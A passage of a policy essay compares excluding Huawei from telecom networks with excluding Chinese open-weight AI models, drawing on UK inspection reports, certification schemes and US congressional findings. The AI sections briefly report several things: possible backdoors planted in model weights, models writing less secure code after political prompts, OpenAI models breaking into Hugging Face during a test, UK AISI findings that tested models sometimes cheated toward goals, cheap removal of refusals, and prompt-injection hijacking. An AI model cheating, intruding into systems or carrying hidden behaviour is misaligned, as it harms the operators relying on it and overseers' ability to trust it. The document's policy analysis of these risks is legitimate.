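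Some supporters of the ban gave other reasons. An opinion piece from The American Legion (2020) credited the Chinese government's handling of COVID-19 with changing British minds, and since March members of the governing party had been pressing Prime Minister Boris Johnson to reconsider relations with China. Politics probably played a part. The NCSC's reasoning explains the ban on new purchases well, but it is a weaker explanation for removing already installed 5G equipment that contained the old chips.

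The episode also gave supporters of exclusion a new argument. A country that relies on inspecting a risky supplier's products also relies on the conditions that make inspection possible, including the supplier's access to chips and software from other countries. A third government can change those conditions at short notice.

Removal has been slow. Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in November 2021, and in October 2022 the government issued legally binding directions to 35 operators. The directions kept the 2027 deadline for 5G but gave operators until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from the core, 11 months longer than the government had proposed. As of December 2026, operators have just over a year left to finish the 5G work. Dowden expected the 2020 decisions to delay the 5G rollout by a total of two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

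### What late removal cost in the United States

The 2012 report did not ban any private purchases. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the largest American carriers mostly avoided Huawei, but smaller ones, many of them rural, kept buying from Huawei and ZTE because the equipment was affordable and worked.

In 2020 Congress created a programme to reimburse smaller carriers for removing, destroying and replacing the equipment, and gave it $1.9 billion. But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, found that the work would cost almost $5 billion, so at first it could cover only about 40% of each carrier's approved costs. Carriers therefore had to remove equipment without enough money to replace it, and some warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, 12 years after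 the committee's warning.

Most of that money went towards replacing equipment that worked. If the carriers had originally bought from Ericsson or Nokia, they would have paid more, but only once. This is the best practical argument for excluding a supplier early. It holds as long as there is a reasonable chance that the government will eventually order the equipment out, even if nobody can prove that the supplier has done something wrong.

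### The same warning about AI models

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China made this argument about AI on 20 November 2026. They published the results of an investigation begun in April. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation covered the origin and training of Chinese open-weight models, how companies acquire them, and whether American companies had any good alternative to expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

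The chairmen describe a pattern in which a foreign product sells at a price that American competitors cannot match, performs well enough and spreads before the government reacts. Their examples are Huawei, ZTE and the Chinese drone maker DJI. Police forces and power companies widely used DJI's products before the government restricted new models of foreign drones in December 2025. The chairmen think AI could be worse, because a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and pass it on inside another product without disclosing where it came from.

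The comparison is convincing as an account of how companies buy technology. According to Bot Mutiny, DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised 25 families of Chinese models and put them to more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. In the part of the report that Bot Mutiny describes, the committees did not accuse DoorDash or the other companies they studied of breaking any law.

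The comparison is much less convincing on control. Fedasiuk points out in *China's AI is spreading fast. Here's how to stop the security risks* that Chinese AI developers are subject to the National Intelligence Law just as Huawei is, so Beijing can probably compel them too. But Gilding's argument also relied on the supplier's maintenance access and its ability to send updates, and downloaded weights give their developer neither. An intelligence agency would have to plant hidden behaviour in the weights before publication, knowing that researchers everywhere could study them, and hope that it survived customers' fine-tuning. That might be possible, but it is harder than the attack the Australians imagined. The case for excluding downloaded models therefore rests mainly on the risks of hidden behaviour and future dependence.

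The committees' fifth finding is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. One piece of evidence is that some models wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts. A standard coding test without such topics would have missed this, although independent researchers did find it. The intelligence committee described the same problem in 2012, when it warned that a product might behave one way in the laboratory and another way in use.

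Other evidence under the same finding concerns a different danger, that attackers will use Chinese models. The committees cite an assessment that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. For an estimated $4,400, someone could cut the share of harmful requests it refuses from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen also describe breaches at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These are serious problems, but excluding the models from American systems would do little about them, because a bank that has never run a Chinese model is just as exposed to a criminal who uses one.

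The report also accuses Chinese developers of theft. In September 2026 three American security agencies said that six leading Chinese developers had used distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones, on an industrial scale. This may justify sanctions, but it does not show that the resulting models are unsafe to run. Governments often have several motives for excluding a supplier, and a particular piece of evidence may support only some of them.

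### What the committees recommended

The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including bans on Chinese-developed models in federal systems, in work for federal agencies and in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure. They did not propose a general ban. The federal bans would have a narrow waiver process. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees also want a standard for recording where a model came from and an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components inside a product. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. Even these supporters of exclusion need inspectors, at least to decide where exclusion should apply and to understand the models that private companies will go on using.

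The two chairmen also want American models to replace the Chinese ones. On the day the report appeared, they urged President Trump to support low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. Countries that excluded Huawei could turn to Ericsson and Nokia, but a company that gives up Chinese open-weight models today would often have to accept a weaker open model or pay for a closed one.

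### Bans in force and under discussion

Some governments already exclude foreign AI products from their own systems. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their IT systems, along with third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). The chairman of the House Select Committee on China responded in a statement, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The Chinese government defended the company, and Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported the commerce ministry's objections. Australia had already ordered its government bodies in February 2025 to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services.

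The most ambitious part of the American order concerns third-party products. Removing an app is easy, because an agency can search its computers for it. Finding every product developed using DeepSeek is much harder. On a broad reading, the order might even cover ordinary software whose programmers used a DeepSeek model to help write the code.

Officials have also discussed wider measures. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", Lawfare reported. Exports to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List need a licence. The administration could also consider procurement bans covering agencies and private companies that serve the government, according to a CNBC report that Slashdot quoted that month. In August a contributor to Just Security proposed combining testing, standards and restrictions for Chinese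 models.

| Measure | Status | What it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| DHS order, October 2026 | In force | DeepSeek products, and other products developed using DeepSeek, in federal civilian agencies |
| Entity List designations | Zhipu is on the list; officials raised the possibility of adding others in July 2026 | American exports to the developer, but not downloads of weights it has already published |
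| Wider procurement ban | Under discussion in July 2026 | Federal agencies and companies that serve them |
| House committees' proposal, November 2026 | Recommendation only | All Chinese-developed models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure functions |

The Entity List is a poor way to keep a model out of American systems. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is on the list, yet Hugging Face used one of its models to investigate a break-in in July 2026. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face during a test that went wrong. Hugging Face first tried leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because it involved real attack commands. It then ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Tom Uren, who described the incident in Lawfare, opposes an outright ban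 partly because it would have taken a useful tool away from the victim of an attack.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The main practical objection to exclusion is that it comes too late for any model already on the internet. The British government could tell 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment, and each operator knew where its base stations were. Nobody knows where every copy of a model is, and neither a developer nor a government can withdraw weights once people have downloaded them. People also make new models from those weights, including more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China.

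These derivatives make it hard to say what a ban covers. An American company might fine-tune a Qwen model so heavily that it behaves quite differently, or use Qwen's answers as training data for a new model. Only the first product contains Chinese weights, in altered form, but either could have inherited something from the original. Legislators would have to decide where Chinese origin ends, and they currently have no test that settles the question.

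Supporters of exclusion can reply that a ban need not reach every copy. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, and the same approach makes sense for bans on use. A government decides what its own agencies run. It can make contractors declare which models their products contain and cancel the contracts of those that lie. Regulators can set rules for power companies, banks and hospitals, which are far fewer than the people who download models. A ban can ignore a student who runs Qwen on a laptop, because the danger to the electricity grid is negligible.

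This reply seems right, although it defends a much smaller policy than keeping Chinese AI out of the country. The reply also depends on companies knowing which models they use. DoorDash could count the Chinese model families it uses, so a large company can keep such records. But Cursor's customers learned from an outsider that its model was built on a Chinese one. A hospital that buys scheduling software may be three or four companies removed from whoever chose the model.

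Australia's telecom rules offer a way to write such a policy. They make the operator responsible for assessing each supplier, and CISC tells operators to find out whether a vendor is selling another company's technology under its own name. A similar duty for critical services would cover a renamed model without requiring the government to list every derivative. But each company in the supply chain would rely on its own supplier's answer, so one false or careless declaration could hide the model's origin from every company after it.

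## The case for common standards for every supplier

Supporters of common standards would check every company's products against the same published requirements, though less closely than the Banbury centre studied Huawei's. They agree with the British officials that attackers exploit flaws in any company's equipment, and they add that a special regime for Huawei does nothing about a badly made router from an American or Swedish company. Common tests also save work, because a manufacturer can pass them once instead of once per country, and a small country without an agency like GCHQ can use the results.

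### How the telecom industry tests its equipment

The industry's main scheme is the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), created by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Its product tests come from 3GPP, which writes technical standards for mobile networks. According to GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025), NESAS is a common baseline to which national agencies can add their own requirements. Manufacturers belong to the group that maintains it, alongside operators, auditors and laboratories, and so help write the rules for testing their own equipment.

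The process starts with an audit of the manufacturer. The manufacturer writes down how it designs, tests, releases and repairs its products, and signs a statement that these processes meet GSMA's requirements. Auditors read the documents and visit the company to see whether its staff work that way. The manufacturer then sends a laboratory one release of one product, with evidence that it followed the audited processes. The laboratory checks the evidence and runs the tests in 3GPP's Security Assurance Specifications (SCAS). One specification covers all equipment, and others cover particular types, such as 5G base stations. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists nine specifications in the first 5G set.

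iTecSpec's *4.3 Security requirements and related test cases related to hardening* reproduces a typical test. The laboratory takes the manufacturer's list of the network services that the product runs and checks that the product reasonably needs each one. It then scans the product to identify the services that are actually running. If the manufacturer had left an undocumented maintenance service switched on, the scan should find it. A service that stayed silent until it received a secret signal would probably escape.

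| | Audit of the manufacturer | Test of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Measured against | GSMA's requirements for development and maintenance | 3GPP's specifications for that type of equipment |
| Who does it | An authorised auditing firm | An authorised laboratory, which the manufacturer chooses |
| Result | Pass only if the company meets every requirement | A report, from which the operator judges whether the product is secure enough |
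| How long it lasts | At most two years under the 2022 rules; each scheme's owner now decides | No expiry date, but a new release needs a new evaluation |

A good result therefore means that a company with sound processes built this release, and that the release did well in the listed tests. It does not cover how an operator configures or maintains the product. 3GPP's description of its method, which GlobalSpec reproduces, also left "enhanced vulnerability analysis" out of scope, whereas analysts at Banbury spent much of their time looking for flaws that were not on any list.

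Suppliers also pay their own examiners under the scheme, a weakness the House intelligence committee had pointed out in 2012. Under the rules in GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2022), the manufacturer picked one of two auditing firms and hired it directly, and GSMA did not review the reports. The manufacturer could also decide which customers saw the laboratory's results, as the trade site Commsrisk complained. The 2025 version is stricter, at least in its written rules. Whoever runs a national version of the scheme, which can be a government agency, now sets the procedure for choosing auditors and can require manufacturers to share their reports.

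NESAS treats suppliers alike. Converge Digest reported that Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and ZTE had all passed the audit by August 2020. atsec's *Telecommunication Industry* lists one laboratory's evaluations, which include products from Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson. The laboratory tested Huawei's and Nokia's network management software against the same two specifications.

### Germany tested products and judged their makers

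Germany tried to combine common standards with a check on the supplier. A 2021 law required operators to use only certified products for critical 5G functions. It also required each manufacturer to guarantee its own trustworthiness in a declaration to the operator.

The declaration was a weak safeguard, since a company acting on secret orders would sign it as readily as an honest one. The interior ministry (BMI) issued detailed rules for telecom suppliers' declarations in October 2021 and withdrew them less than a year later in its *Allgemeinverfügung zum Widerruf der Allgemeinverfügung* (2022). In November 2025 parliament replaced the section of the law that had required the declarations. The new section, in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie und zur Regelung wesentlicher Grundzüge des Informationssicherheitsmanagements* (2025), does not mention them. It lets the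 ministry ban a manufacturer's critical components in any critical sector, from energy to water. One ground the ministry can consider is that a foreign state can oblige the manufacturer to co-operate.

Germany's certification duty came late, taking effect on 1 January 2026 at the earliest, according to *Public 5G Networks*, a page from BSI, the country's cybersecurity agency. For equipment in the network core, only a certificate under BSI's own version of NESAS is valid. BSI added a systematic vulnerability assessment to that version in July 2025. Euro Security's *Bitkom* reported that the industry association Bitkom had asked for globally recognised certificates instead of a German variant.

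By then the government had decided what to do about Huawei. In July 2024 it agreed contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica that require them to remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026. They must also replace the critical functions of the two companies' management systems in the rest of the 5G network by the end of 2029. BMI's *Greater security and technological sovereignty for the German 5G mobile network* (2024) lists three things the ministry examined, none of them the quality of the equipment: whether a foreign government controlled the manufacturer, whether the manufacturer had taken part in activities that harmed German or allied security, and whether using its components fitted German, EU and NATO security policy.

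The contracts demanded less than the government had wanted, which was the complete removal of Huawei technology by 2026, according to heise online's *German 5G networks*. Operators warned of higher costs and worse service, and they might have claimed damages. The deadline for the core was easy to accept because Huawei already had hardly any role there. The management software matters more because it controls the antennas and base stations. As recently as May 2026, atsec evaluated a Huawei product of this kind, but a perfect score would not have changed the German contracts.

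The public cannot judge whether either half of the German policy has worked. In the Bundestag's *Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Verhinderung eines Datenabflusses über Telekommunikationskomponenten des Herstellers Huawei* (2026), the government refused to say whether Huawei equipment had been involved in any security incidents, because the answer could reveal what its intelligence services can detect. Operators' security audits, held every two years, cover the certification duty, but the government treats the results as business secrets.

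### The European draft and the British Act

The EU began with a non-binding recommendation on 5G security, which the European Commission issued in 2019. In January 2020, member states agreed on a "toolbox" that combined security requirements for all operators with restrictions on high-risk suppliers in sensitive parts of the network, but each country decided how much of it to adopt.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would make this guidance binding. The proposal would also extend the rules beyond telecoms and allow the EU itself to assess and exclude suppliers, according to Kara (2026) in *EU’s Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology*. Consequences for a supplier would range from exclusion from certification to bans on buying and using its products, according to *Der CSA2*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm CMS.

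Excluding high-risk suppliers from certification would be a mistake. Buyers can learn about a product's security from a certificate as long as it depends only on the product. If the EU refused certificates to some companies for political reasons, a missing certificate could mean either that the product was insecure or that its maker was Chinese, and a buyer outside the EU might care about only one of those reasons.

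Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 separates general security duties from restrictions on particular vendors. One part requires every operator to identify and reduce the security risks in its network, whoever made the equipment. The regulator, Ofcom, enforces these duties and can fine an operator up to 10% of its turnover. Another part lets ministers designate a vendor on national security grounds and tell operators how far they may use its products. Ministers used this power to issue the Huawei directions of October 2022.

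### What Salt Typhoon shows

The best evidence for common standards comes from break-ins by hackers working for the Chinese state, widely known as Salt Typhoon. In August 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a warning about them with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners, based on investigations in several countries. The hackers exploited vulnerabilities in the large routers that form telecom companies' backbones and connect them to customers. These routers are hard to monitor, and the hackers often altered their settings and built-in software to stay inside unnoticed.

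Several of the flaws were already public and affected products from Cisco, an American company. The victims included the largest American carriers, which had mostly avoided Huawei. So Chinese intelligence could get into these networks through ordinary flaws, without a Chinese supplier. A carrier that had spent its whole security budget on replacing Huawei equipment would have been just as exposed.

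The break-ins are much weaker evidence of how dangerous a hostile supplier would be. Salt Typhoon had to find vulnerable routers and hide in them, and investigators eventually discovered the group. As Simeon Gilding argued, a state that directed a supplier could skip the search. Investigators are also less likely to discover an attack that looks like the supplier's maintenance.

Product certificates probably would not have kept Salt Typhoon out either. Laboratories test a release when it is new, but these hackers succeeded partly because operators were running equipment with flaws that the manufacturer had already fixed. NESAS leaves installing those fixes to the operator. Salt Typhoon is therefore a stronger argument for duties on every operator, like those in the British Act, than for tests on every product.

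### Good equipment from a supplier nobody trusts

Critics object that a standard can show whether a product meets a minimum level of quality, but not what its maker intends. Huawei's case supports this objection. It passed the same NESAS audit as Ericsson, but four years later the German government still made operators agree to remove Huawei's critical components from their 5G cores and replace the critical functions of its management systems. The government could do this without disputing the audit's findings, because the audit had not assessed Huawei's intentions.

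Supporters can accept this and leave the question of intent to ministers, as the British Act does. Doing so spares laboratories from having to find a technical excuse for a political decision, and it makes ministers defend their own judgement about a foreign state. The products that replace an excluded supplier's also have to pass the tests, which matters because Salt Typhoon got into networks through equipment that nobody had proposed to ban.

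The reply is sound, but it is also a large concession. Common standards can improve every supplier's equipment without settling whether to buy from Huawei. They also work less well when a political decision is near, since a company that expects to be excluded has little reason to pay for tests. Some buyers would also rather skip the tests. BDEW, the German energy industry's association, wanted a simple list of untrustworthy manufacturers. It argued that the ministry's case-by-case reviews did not evidently improve security and would slow the grid's expansion.

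### The same rules for every AI model

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, and officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO* (2026) urged Britain not to copy an American ban, which would most hurt British firms that cannot afford the largest American developers' fees. It also argued that a ban would have done nothing about the most alarming event of that month, when OpenAI's models, running in an American data centre, broke into Hugging Face. In the same week the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests models, published research in which every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal.

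These examples support common tests in the same way that Salt Typhoon does. They show that a domestic model can be dangerous, so a government that checks only foreign ones will miss a great deal. But Chatham House also says that a model's origin is of little use in deciding how to govern it. That does not follow, because even if every model has faults, somebody could have planted another fault in only one of them. The article's advice that Britain should build on its ability to evaluate models is sound whether or not origin matters.

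Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every capable model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cyberattack ability, help with biological weapons and escape from human control before it enters the US market. The government could withdraw a model if later tests found a problem. The article notes that China already screens models before public release, although mainly to control content. Withdrawal would work well for hosted models, but once a model's weights have been downloaded, it could only stop new sales and hosting.

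Fedasiuk proposes minimum standards for models hosted by American cloud companies. A model would have to reach a threshold in standard safety tests, such as those the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses to measure how easily users can trick a model into obeying harmful requests. The rule would cover the many companies that rent a hosted copy, but not those that download the weights elsewhere. He expects it to exclude many Chinese models without naming China.

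A neutral rule can affect some suppliers more than others and still be fair, if it tests something that matters. Resistance to harmful requests is very important for a public chatbot, whose users may be criminals. It matters less for a model that sorts a hospital's email, where the user is the hospital and the danger is that instructions hidden in a message will hijack the model. A standard for critical services would also need to test for this kind of hijacking. Otherwise, it would exclude some models for the wrong reasons and admit others that are easy to hijack.

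Fedasiuk also suggests a certificate for weights, modelled on the safety marks that the American company Underwriters Laboratories awards to electrical goods. He concedes that no certificate can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor. For federal contractors, he would add a geographic rule banning models that process data on servers accessible to foreign adversaries. The Atlantic Council also wants security standards shared with allies, and thinks the government can decline to buy particular AI products without barring private companies from using them. Both proposals resemble the British telecom law, with common tests for everyone and a separate political decision for the most sensitive customers.

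AI has no established equivalent of NESAS. Auditors can certify a company under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how the company manages its AI work. This certification resembles the NESAS audit of manufacturers, but it does not cover how any particular model behaves.

### Could other countries accept China's certificates?

China has an AI testing programme that issues certificates. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024. In the 2026 round, companies register their products, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI. The tests cover coding models, agents, smartphones with AI features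 and platforms for building models.

CAICT does report bad results. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, whose products many foreign companies use. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable risk", the safest category. Its November 2025 report also describes how Peking University researchers found a short phrase about paths in a tree diagram that made DeepSeek's R1 model reason without stopping. An attacker could use such a flaw to tie up a service, so a foreign operator would want to know about it.

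But CAICT anonymises most of its results, and a foreign hospital that runs a Qwen model needs results for that exact model. CAICT is also too close to the state that foreign buyers worry about. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* noted that people from the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security helped write CAICT's 2025 governance report. If the Chinese government had ordered a developer to plant a backdoor, nobody abroad could rely on a government institute to disclose it.

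Other governments could therefore use CAICT's work as evidence about accidental flaws, but they should not accept its certificates in place of their own tests. Its reports of flaws are the most credible, because a Chinese institute gains little by inventing faults in Chinese products. They are also easy to check when a model's weights are open. If CAICT named the exact version and published the test, a laboratory in London could download that version and repeat the test within days.

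Formal recognition is much less likely. GSMA encourages the owners of NESAS schemes to accept auditors and laboratories that other schemes have authorised, but Germany still requires its own certificate for core equipment. China would presumably distrust a certificate from CAISI as much as the United States would distrust one from CAICT. Just Security proposes a neutral international agency whose assessments all governments would accept, and suggests inviting China to help design it. Such an agency could settle disputes over test results, but each government would still have to decide which suppliers it trusts.

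## What the British reports established and what they did not

Between 2015 and 2021 the Oversight Board published seven annual reports on the evaluation centre in Banbury. In the first three it told the government that the centre had provided the assurance ministers wanted. From 2018 it offered only "limited assurance", because the inspectors had found much badly built software and little sign that Huawei could change how it worked. They reported no sabotage by the Chinese state, but they could never rule it out.

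### How the official judgement changed

In March 2015 the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". Outsiders could hardly check this, because the board published almost no technical results from the previous year's nine evaluations. The Register (2015) remarked that the report did not describe the technology or threats the centre had investigated. The board used the same wording in its 2016 and 2017 reports, but changed its judgement in July 2018.

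| Report | Technical work covered | Judgement | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 2014 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | GCHQ was satisfied with the scope and quality of the centre's work |
| May 2016 | 2015 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | GCHQ was still satisfied, although Huawei's code fell below industry good practice |
| July 2017 | 2016 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | The board concluded that the centre had met its obligations |
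| July 2018 | 2017 | "Limited assurance" | Inspectors could not trace the code they read to the software in use, and some components would soon lose support |
| March 2019 | 2018 | "Limited assurance" | Huawei had made no material progress, and inspectors had found further defects |
| September 2020 | 2019 | "Limited assurance" | Huawei had made limited progress |
| June 2021 | 2020 | "No overall improvement" in engineering quality | Huawei was repairing known faults, but inspectors kept finding others |

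The table probably does not show Huawei's software getting worse. In 2016, when the official judgement was still favourable, the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that Huawei's code had improved over five years but was still below industry good practice. Programs were needlessly complicated, the same code appeared in many places, and a large change in a product's software could come with only a small change in its version number. Three of the flaws the centre found in 2015 were serious enough to require specific action in operators' live networks.

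The inspectors' knowledge and their willingness to believe Huawei's promises changed more than the software did. In 2016 the centre wrote a report on Huawei's poor control over its source code and over the tools that turn it into finished software. Huawei rejected the findings, but the NCSC later decided that the problems were real and ran across the company's product lines, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. In July 2017 the board still used the words "sufficiently mitigated", although the centre had already described some of the faults that soon changed the board's mind. The board came close to admitting this in 2018, when it noted that its previous report had described two problems that limited any assurance it could give.

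An official rating like this can lag well behind the evidence it is based on. A foreign government that read only the conclusion of the 2017 report would have learned very little about the state of Huawei's software.

The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in 2019 that "limited assurance" was a judgment about whether the inspectors could keep supplying the information that operators needed to manage the risks over the long term. The board was not commenting on how secure British networks were at the time, and did not mean that they had become more vulnerable. It could give even limited assurance only because the centre's work had left the defects "fairly well understood". In an emergency, the NCSC could tell Huawei how to repair equipment that was already in Britain, as it did once in 2019. That would be much harder for a product that nobody at the centre had examined, so the board warned that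 future products would be difficult to manage.

The HCSEC Oversight Board did not repeat the phrase in its June 2021 conclusions. Huawei had effectively repaired every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020 and was on schedule with older problems. But the centre kept finding issues, and the board saw no overall improvement towards the quality that the NCSC expected. There was still no good evidence that Huawei had stopped making the same kinds of mistake. The NCSC nevertheless expected to give better assurance in future because it thought the Telecommunications (Security) Bill, then before Parliament, would make every supplier's equipment more secure, though no inspection result yet supported that forecast.

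The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. That subsidiary was on the American Entity List, which made it harder for the inspectors to obtain some testing tools and equipment. On 1 November 2020 Huawei, with the NCSC's agreement, moved the centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly but which was not on the list. Huawei told the board that the centre would continue on the same model through 2021. However, the board expected operators to submit far fewer new products, because the NCSC had advised operators in July 2020 to stop buying some of Huawei's equipment.

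### What the inspectors found in a 4G base station

The most detailed published findings concern one product, the eNodeB, the base station of a 4G network. Huawei had a programme to improve how it wrote software, and in June 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board asked the centre to find out whether the programme was working. The centre compared two versions of the base station's software, and the later one should have included the improvements. The NCSC hoped to see broad and consistent progress in the later version, though it did not expect it to be flawless. The board published two examples from the results in detail.

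One concerned OpenSSL, a free code library that many programmers use to encrypt connections. It often processes data straight from the network, some of which an attacker may have written, so flaws in it can be dangerous. When somebody finds one, the maintainers publish a corrected version, and a manufacturer with a single copy in its product can simply replace it. The earlier base station software contained 70 full copies of four OpenSSL versions, 304 partial copies of 14 versions, and fragments of ten versions, along with many OpenSSL files that Huawei's programmers had altered.

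If researchers announced a new flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei's engineers would have to find every copy, work out which ones contained the flaw and repair each of those. If they missed one of the 70 full copies, an attacker who could reach it might still get in. The altered files would be even harder to repair, because the official fix might not work on them.

The later version was much tidier, with six full copies of two OpenSSL versions and 17 partial copies of three. But the fragments and altered files remained, and the software appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. The board did not say how many of these flaws an attacker could have reached in a working base station.

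The problem went beyond the base station. During the Shanghai visit when the board ordered the comparison, NCSC staff also had Huawei's engineers search the company's live development database. The search showed that Huawei permitted an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions in its products, including unsupported versions with known flaws.

The board's other example was about how the software handles memory. In C, a programming language common in this kind of equipment, a program can copy data into a space that is too small for it. If the program sets aside room for 100 characters and an attacker sends 500, the remaining 400 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The equipment may crash, but an attacker who chooses those characters carefully can sometimes make it run their own instructions. Safer versions of the copying functions check how much room there is and copy no more than fits.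 Programmers were supposed to use them under Huawei's own coding standard, mandatory since 2013.

The centre counted both kinds in the finished software of one circuit board, which handles communication with the public side of the network.

| Kind of function | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a block of data (`memcpy` and similar) | More than 5,000 | More than 600 | About 11% |
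| Copies a piece of text (`strcpy` and similar) | More than 1,400 | More than 400 | About 22% |
| Assembles text from several values (`sprintf` and similar) | More than 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

Before a compiler translates a C program, it makes any substitutions that the programmers have defined. One definition in Huawei's source code replaced `SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count)` with `memcpy(dest, src, count)`. This dropped `destMax`, the amount of room at the destination, so the function could not check whether the data would fit. Somebody reading the program would see a function with "safe" in its name, but the base station would run the unsafe one.

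Another definition kept the safe function but gave it the size of the incoming data as the size of the available space. The function's check therefore always passes, even when the data is too large to fit.

The board wrote that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice". But programmers sometimes use substitutions like these for a less sinister reason, to make old code work under new rules without rewriting it. Either way, an auditor or manager who searched the source code for safe-looking names would have got the wrong impression.

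From its ordinary evaluations, the centre also reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords, weak encryption and memory errors in publicly accessible parts of the software. Some serious flaws that the centre had reported in earlier versions of a product remained in newer ones. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, the NCSC attributed the 2019 increase to more effective inspectors and a few very poorly written components, rather than to a further decline in Huawei's quality.

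### An operating system about to lose its support

In September 2017, NCSC staff visiting Shenzhen to discuss other problems noticed that Huawei was not properly managing some of the software it bought from other companies. The most important case was a real-time operating system, which allocates a circuit board's processor and memory and ensures that urgent tasks run on time. The system's maker would end mainstream support in 2020, but Huawei planned to keep many of the products that used it in service for longer.

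The operating system's design was also weak. All the programs on a board shared one memory space and ran as a single user, so a flaw in any program could let an attacker take over everything running on the same copy of the operating system. A flaw in one app on a modern phone does not normally expose all the others. The extended support Huawei bought from the operating system's maker would provide fixes for new flaws but could not change the design.

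The possible replacements carried risks too. Huawei wanted to move the boards to its own operating system, based on Linux, but old programs might not run correctly on it and some boards were not powerful enough to run it. In 2019 the NCSC reviewed Huawei's plans for maintaining the new system and found them unsustainable. Meanwhile, American sanctions had probably made it harder for Huawei to get support for the old system.

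Replacement took 18 months to begin. By December 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards in Britain, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, it reported in 2021. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which does not mean they were repaired, and the Oversight Board did not say whether operators had taken all of them out of service. The remaining 25% were still in use and supported.

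More than three years after the discovery, Huawei and the operators had fixed just over half of the boards. The Oversight Board still called the progress in 2020 remarkable, because engineers often had to visit the equipment in person during a pandemic. It thought a national-scale risk remained but the work planned for 2021 would make it manageable.

This is probably the best evidence in the reports that inspection was worthwhile. Huawei had not noticed the problem. A test of one product on one day might well have missed it too, because the operating system still had support in 2017 and the danger was that this support would end. Inspectors with long-term access to the company could foresee the problem, although they could not make anyone fix it quickly.

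### A repair that created another weakness

In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-access equipment, which connects customers' lines to an operator's network. The flaws were in particularly poor code that interprets messages from the customer's side, and the old operating system lacked the modern defences that might have limited the damage. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that operators had to take "extraordinary action" to reduce the risk.

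Huawei delivered a repair on time, but its engineers had also added a command that switched off the product's defence-in-depth checks, the extra protections meant to limit an attack when another defence fails. An attacker who had gained enough access to enter commands on the equipment could therefore have switched off those protections. The board said this showed "a complete lack of security awareness".

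The NCSC demanded a complete rewrite of the faulty code and a new security design for the product. By the 2020 report, Huawei had changed a significant amount of the code but had not rewritten all of it. A year later the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei had dealt with all the original vulnerabilities and rewritten some of the code, which the centre had examined again.

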